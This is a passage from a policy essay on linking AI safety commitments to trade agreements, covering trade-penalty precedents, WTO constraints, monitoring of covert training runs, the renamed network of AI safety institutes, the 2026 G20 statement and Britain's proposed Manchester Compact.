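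Cambodia's experience suggests that trade benefits can secure some reforms but not others. In 1999 the United States offered to raise Cambodia's garment quota by up to 14 percent a year if working conditions in its factories improved. The International Labour Organization inspected the factories and reported gradual progress. In 2020 the EU withdrew tariff preferences from about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to Europe over human rights abuses, including the suppression of the opposition. The government did not restore the main opposition party, which its courts had dissolved in 2017. Improving factories posed little risk to Cambodia's rulers, but they could have lost power in a free election. A government that sees advanced AI as essential to its military strength may likewise refuse safety commitments even if it faces a tariff.

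Even an enforceable clause can fail in a dispute. In 2008, American and Guatemalan unions complained that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws, as its trade agreement with the United States required. Nine years later, a panel accepted that Guatemala had failed to protect some workers, but rejected the American case because the United States had not proved that the failures affected trade. An AI clause should not require proof of harm to trade. It would also need a much faster procedure, because a leading AI model may be obsolete within a year.

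Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. The review only partly supports this claim. It synthesized 224 studies and found that treaties had mostly failed, except those governing trade and finance, a category that doesn't include a safety treaty with a trade penalty attached. But the review also found that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that could make other treaties more effective, which is a better reason to try the penalty.

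### Protectionism and trade law

A government could use safety as an excuse to keep out foreign competitors. Limão quotes the economist Kym Anderson's complaint that producers and some environmental groups find it useful to call for import restrictions together. Domestic AI companies could similarly ally with safety campaigners to press for a standard that only those companies can meet.

Linkage can encourage trade protection even if the safety rule is sincerely meant. Conconi reports a later model by Limão in which a large country trades tariff cuts for a small country's cooperation on labour or environmental standards. The large country gains leverage by raising its tariffs on countries outside the deal, at their expense, because the discount it can offer its partner becomes more valuable. With a general tariff of 5 percent, it can offer a cut of at most 5 points, but with a tariff of 15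 percent it can offer up to 15.

An independent certifier and a standard that applies equally to domestic companies would make abuse harder. They would also help the restrictions comply with WTO law, which allows trade restrictions for safety and security if they are not disguised protectionism. Trager and colleagues think their import and export limits would probably qualify, provided they effectively reduce risks from AI. A uniform club tariff would be much harder to defend, because a duty on goods such as shoes does not directly make AI safer. Nordhaus accepted that his climate club would need changes to trade law. For now, a country that loses a WTO case can block the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeal body has not had enough members to hear cases since 2019. This makes it easier both to impose a club tariff and to retaliate against one.

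### Breaches that nobody sees

A secret training run leaves far less evidence than a tariff increase, which exporters notice at once because governments publish their tariffs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists covert state-backed projects among the ways its plan could fail.

In the earlier example, a government might keep its trade promise but secretly break the safety promise, perhaps by training one forbidden model. It would gain 5 and, if caught, lose all 9 units of future cooperation. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, the threat of that loss deters cheating only when 9*p* is at least 5, so *p* must be at least about 56 percent. A more valuable trade agreement lowers the required chance. If trade were worth 12 instead of 6, 33 percent would be enough. But a heavier penalty also makes a false accusation more damaging,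 and a government with poor evidence may hesitate to break off trade with a major partner.

Better monitoring would therefore strengthen such an agreement more than heavier tariffs would. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that if the major powers tracked the location of all AI chips, secret data centres would be much less likely. It also considers a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Chip tracking would work less well against projects that needed few chips or used chips bought before it began.

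The International Atomic Energy Agency learned of secret nuclear sites in Iraq only after the Gulf War of 1991. It then began to use intelligence from member states, with strict limits on which staff could see it, as Trager and colleagues describe. An AI inspectorate could also use such intelligence, but states with leading developers would worry that inspectors might pass on trade secrets as well as evidence of breaches.

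Trade penalties suit promises that outsiders can check, such as passing a testing law, funding a regulator, reporting large data centres or admitting inspectors. A country can keep all of these promises and still run a secret project, but the project would be harder to hide, and refusing an inspection would be a visible breach that other members could punish.

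## What linkage does to international coordination

In late 2026, international coordination on AI consists of a network of ten testing bodies, a few non-binding declarations, and a British plan to get an agreement on AI safety from the G20. No government can yet send inspectors to another country's AI developers. The United States belongs to both the network and the G20 and is bargaining over tariffs with most of their other members, so its trade disputes could easily affect cooperation in either.

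### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two months before President Biden left office. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. China is not a member. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reports that the agenda covered AI-generated content, tests of large general-purpose models, and risk assessments of advanced systems.

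The network announced the results of its first joint test at the launch. In the second test, in February 2025, members examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third dealt with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Nine members appear in the participant lists for both later tests, including the list in the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, but the United States appears in neither.

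Tariffs are a poor explanation for its absence. The second test ended about three weeks after Trump took office, so participants had probably settled their roles before his inauguration. American officials also attended the network's meeting in July 2025 and hosted the next one in San Diego that December.

At the July meeting, members discussed renaming the network, after Britain and the United States had renamed their own institutes. The head of the South Korean institute said some members opposed the proposal (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). In San Diego, members agreed to rename the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had led the calls for a new name, Yoo reports (2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*). The Korean official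 said the name changed because AI had changed quickly and the network had to realign its priorities.

Britain also took over as coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced on 9 December 2025. The United States suspended the technology deal that same week, so if Britain hoped the new name would please Washington, it got little in return.

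The new purpose is narrower. Members now work on how to measure what a model can do, which they can agree on without agreeing on what to do about the result. American aims are also more openly national than before. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the US center takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "advocate for U.S. interests". Other members presumably pursue their own interests too, but a partner that reads this may wonder whether the Americans favour a test because it is accurate or because American models do well on it.

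The network's work has continued. All ten members were still in it when it met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The third joint test had shown that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. The Singaporean and Korean institutes, which both still have "safety" in their names, followed up by testing agents on 12 routine office and web tasks, such as setting up a new employee (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

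### The Paris declaration

The Paris summit of February 2025 was the third in the series that began at Bletchley. About 60 governments, including China's and India's, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign.

Vice President Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He complained about the cost of European privacy and platform laws, and said America would not accept foreign governments tightening restrictions on its technology companies. Ten days later Trump signed the memorandum that threatened tariffs over such laws, so the speech was also an early sign of the trade policy.

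Britain's official reasons were different. The government said the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Many safety researchers also found the text weak, so a government that cared about AI risks could have refused to sign on those grounds. But The Guardian quoted a Labour MP who thought Britain had little room to depart from the American position and feared that American companies might stop working with the UK institute if Britain looked too restrictive. Starmer was also about to visit Washington, where he hoped to avoid tariffs, though no published evidence ties the refusal to those talks.

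Trade pressure could weaken coordination in four ways. Governments may grow wary of new rules, countries may stop sharing test results, some may align with one large partner, and others may form groups without it.

### Wariness about new rules

The best evidence for this channel is still the British AI bill, which ministers delayed partly because of Trump's election, according to people who knew about it. The EU's delay of its rules for high-risk AI is weaker evidence, because late technical standards explain most of it.

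Burnham has decided to seek international principles before a British law. The G20 adopts its texts by consensus, so the United States can block any principle it dislikes. If British ministers wait for the G20, Washington can slow down a British law without mentioning tariffs or Britain.

In September 2026 more than 20 other leaders, including figures from Finland and Norway, called for mandatory safety tests, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed body to oversee frontier models, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney signed what appears to be the same call, although his country depends heavily on the American market and had already given up a tax under threat. This suggests that trade exposure does not stop a government from speaking out. But Canada has not passed a testing law,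 which would be much harder than signing a call.

### Test results that stop at the border

The US government has shown that it can quickly stop the flow of information, most recently in September 2026, when it asked developers to withhold models from the UK institute. That request had a security reason and no known link to trade, so it is evidence only that a trade dispute could interrupt testing.

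The international network mostly shares methods, which its members publish anyway, so a trade dispute over steel would do it little harm. Sharing findings about unreleased models is more vulnerable because it depends on a developer's consent and on trust between two governments.

A British government facing a new tariff could also withhold its institute's findings from the US center, which has far less money for testing. This would be poor retaliation, because British hospitals and banks use the same American models and would share the risk if a flaw went unfixed. There is no sign that Britain has considered it.

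### Alignment with one large partner

Some US agreements, such as those with Malaysia and Cambodia, require the partner to consult the United States before making certain digital trade agreements with other countries. The evidence of US influence is more ambiguous in the network of AI safety institutes and at the Paris summit, because governments may have agreed with the United States for their own reasons. Britain, for example, removed "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, four months before the United States did, so it was not simply copying the American change.

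Even sincere alignment can damage coordination. Institutes that take their priorities from the US center share blind spots and may also neglect subjects outside its mandate. The network's record since the name change is fairly reassuring, because Singapore and South Korea chose to work on accidental leaks, which have little to do with weapons or foreign adversaries.

### Groups without the United States

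On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists three areas of work:

- Standards: the two countries will develop compatible standards for AI security and choose priorities for common international ones.
- Information: they will share more about AI risks, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, and exchange lessons on making their societies more resilient.
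- Technical work: their institutes will regularly compare notes on new abilities, risks and test methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The announcement came two days after The Telegraph reported that British testers had regained access to American models, so the dispute may have encouraged it. But the partnership dates from May 2024 and might well have been due for renewal anyway. The announcement also builds on a 2025 growth and innovation partnership but sets no trade condition.

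The partnership is also not really independent of the United States. Five Eyes, a five-country intelligence alliance, includes the US, and British and Canadian testers still need American developers to give them the most capable models. The partnership would let the two countries pool staff and methods during another cutoff, but they would have few frontier models to test.

Canada has gone further in seeking other partners. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, held a meeting of like-minded ministers on AI safety on 18 September, three days before the launch of the call that Carney signed. The Cabinet Office's list of both countries' recent actions includes Carney's signature but only Burnham's G20 plan for Britain, which suggests that Britain had not signed.

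### The G20 statement of September 2026

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026. Before ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new institutions to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who also negotiates tariffs, hosted the meeting with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who had set the terms for reviving the British technology deal.

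On 2 September the G20 ministers adopted a statement that calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing them to take part in international discussions. Lutnick said all 20 members agreed to it, according to IANS (2026). Washington got less than it had asked for, because the statement does not rule out a new international body, but governments that oppose one can cite the sovereignty language.

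The same sentence could be awkward for the United States. When Washington demands softer enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, the EU can cite that sentence to argue that each country should make its own policies on emerging technology.

The ministers also adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under these principles, governments should rely on existing rules where possible, limit new ones to gaps, and consider what people lose when a technology arrives late. A law on pre-release testing could fit these principles, since there is arguably a gap where rules for medical devices or cars do not cover a chatbot's ability to help someone make a weapon.

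Other parts of the statement treat AI rules as a trade matter. Ministers affirmed that technical regulations should avoid unnecessary obstacles to trade, and they want to address barriers such as involuntary technology transfer. An American negotiator could use that phrase against a law requiring developers to hand over a model's weights. The statement encourages members to "advance measurement science for AI", which is close to the network's new purpose, but it does not mention tests for dangerous abilities. It also affirms that consumers will decide through free competition which models best meet their needs, although consumers cannot judge whether a model could help someone attack a power station.

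### The Manchester Compact

On 29 November 2026 the UK institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the institute published the next day. Besides warning about oversight and control, they wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

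Burnham cited the letter when he set out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" to a parliamentary committee. He wants the G20 to agree the compact in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails, and comparing them with the September texts roughly shows how far the other members, especially the United States, would have to change their positions.

| Guardrail in Burnham's plan | Closest point in the September texts | What is missing |
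|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | "Secure and trustworthy" AI | Any commitment to human control |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Voluntary sharing of knowledge between countries | Any duty for developers |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Better measurement science | Outside checks on developers |
| AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get it | Use of AI in healthcare and other public services | Specific measures against misuse |

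The fourth guardrail should be the easiest to agree on. The third is probably the hardest, because it implies giving outsiders access to a company's models. The compact has no published text yet, so it is unclear whether any of this would be binding. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, and the institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit this December.

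### Can Britain lead while it bargains with Washington?

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. Britain has good technical credentials for that role. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) notes that Britain organised the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 governments. Britain also coordinates the network of safety institutes, and Washington cannot take away either credential.

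The institute's early access to American models helps make British warnings credible, but Washington could cut off that access again. Britain also faces a tariff threat over its digital services tax and wants to revive the rest of the technology deal. A British minister who pressed hard for independent checks would have to consider all three, even if no American official mentioned them.

A country with less at stake, such as Norway, might write a stricter text. But it would still need American consent to get that text through the G20, which limits the value of its independence. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs both the United States and China on board. Britain's dependence on Washington has an advantage, since its officials talk to their American counterparts constantly. That dependence also creates a risk that Britain will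 agree to a weaker text in private before other countries can defend a stronger one.

Publishing the institute's proposed standards early would reduce this danger, because everyone could see what Britain later gave up. Britain could also share the drafting with countries whose trade disputes with Washington are different or less serious.

Britain's domestic policy is a further handicap. The government wants independent experts to be able to check developers everywhere, but Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds has rejected a law that would require such checks in Britain. Other governments may reasonably ask why they should promise more than the host does.

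American opposition may soften. After discussing AI with Xi, Trump told NBC in November that minimum guardrails would be good. But he prefers developers to police themselves, and he presided as AI companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as Butcher reports. The most realistic version of the compact for 2027 may be one in which governments endorse promises that companies have already made and add a way to verify them.

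### What trade talks can offer

Technical networks have weaknesses that trade talks do not. The institutes' directors have met on the sidelines of machine-learning conferences, and they did not publish their first guide to good practice until July 2026, 20 months after the network's launch. At Chapel Hill, ministers from 20 governments agreed on a text in two days, though their officials had worked on it beforehand. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended in person, and a meeting of test engineers would be unlikely to draw either of them.

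Trade talks also have deadlines that matter to presidents. The AI dialogue between the United States and China came out of a summit that also dealt with tariffs and rare earths, and without those subjects the two leaders might not have met. Linkage could also bring in money for safety work. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content when the network began, a small sum beside the chip sales and investments in a typical trade deal. A safety clause that took a tiny share of the deal's money could pay for a lot of testing.

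Common rules save money too. If preparing a model for one country's test takes a developer 4 weeks of staff time, preparing it for ten countries with different tests takes 40. If all ten accept one test and each asks for half a week of extra work on local risks, the total falls to 9 weeks. The saving is the same whether the common test is strict or lax, so it is a reason to agree on a test but not a reason to prefer a strict or lax one. Trade negotiators who care only about the saving will tend to choose an easy test.

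A package deal could help the Manchester Compact if Britain offered to drop its digital services tax in return for the United States accepting independent checks on frontier models. Neither government has publicly proposed this, and it would have the same weakness as trading the tax for the technology deal, because a later American administration could abandon a non-binding compact. The offer would make more sense if the United States had to deliver first, for example by guaranteeing the UK institute's access to new models in a binding agreement.

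There is also a practical argument for negotiating some subjects separately. In the week of the Chapel Hill meeting, China only partly accepted a separate statement by G20 finance ministers because it objected to passages on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). The technology ministers still reached their agreement. If a single text had covered both subjects, China's objection could have delayed all of it.

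### Data that could settle the question

One 17-day interruption is far too little to show a pattern. The most useful record would be a log of when each safety institute received each new model, which versions and tools its testers could use, and the reason for any delay. Researchers could compare these dates with those of tariff threats and trade talks. If delays clustered around trade disputes even for models without unusual cyber abilities, the case that linkage harms testing would be much stronger.

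For laws and declarations, researchers could compare governments that depend heavily on exports to the United States with similar ones that do not. Suppose 12 of 30 heavily dependent countries had signed the September call, and 20 of 30 less dependent ones had. The gap of 27 percentage points would suggest that trade exposure matters, but rich countries with strong AI institutes might be more likely to sign for other reasons. A better design would follow the same governments over time and check whether they shelved AI bills more often after a tariff threat than in months without one. Almost every country has faced new American tariffs since 2025, which leaves few unaffected countries to compare.

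Early drafts of the G20 statement would show which government added the sentence on sovereignty, what it replaced, and whether anyone gave way on AI in return for something on trade. British cabinet papers could provide similar evidence about the Paris refusal and the AI bill, but the National Archives normally receives such papers only after 20 years.

These records would not measure safety, which would require knowing how many serious flaws each institute found, how quickly developers fixed them, and how many another institute had missed. Researchers could then estimate how much a month without British testing would reduce safety, or how many flaws a merged test would miss. Developers and security agencies have good reasons to keep the details secret, but the institutes could publish monthly totals without describing the flaws.
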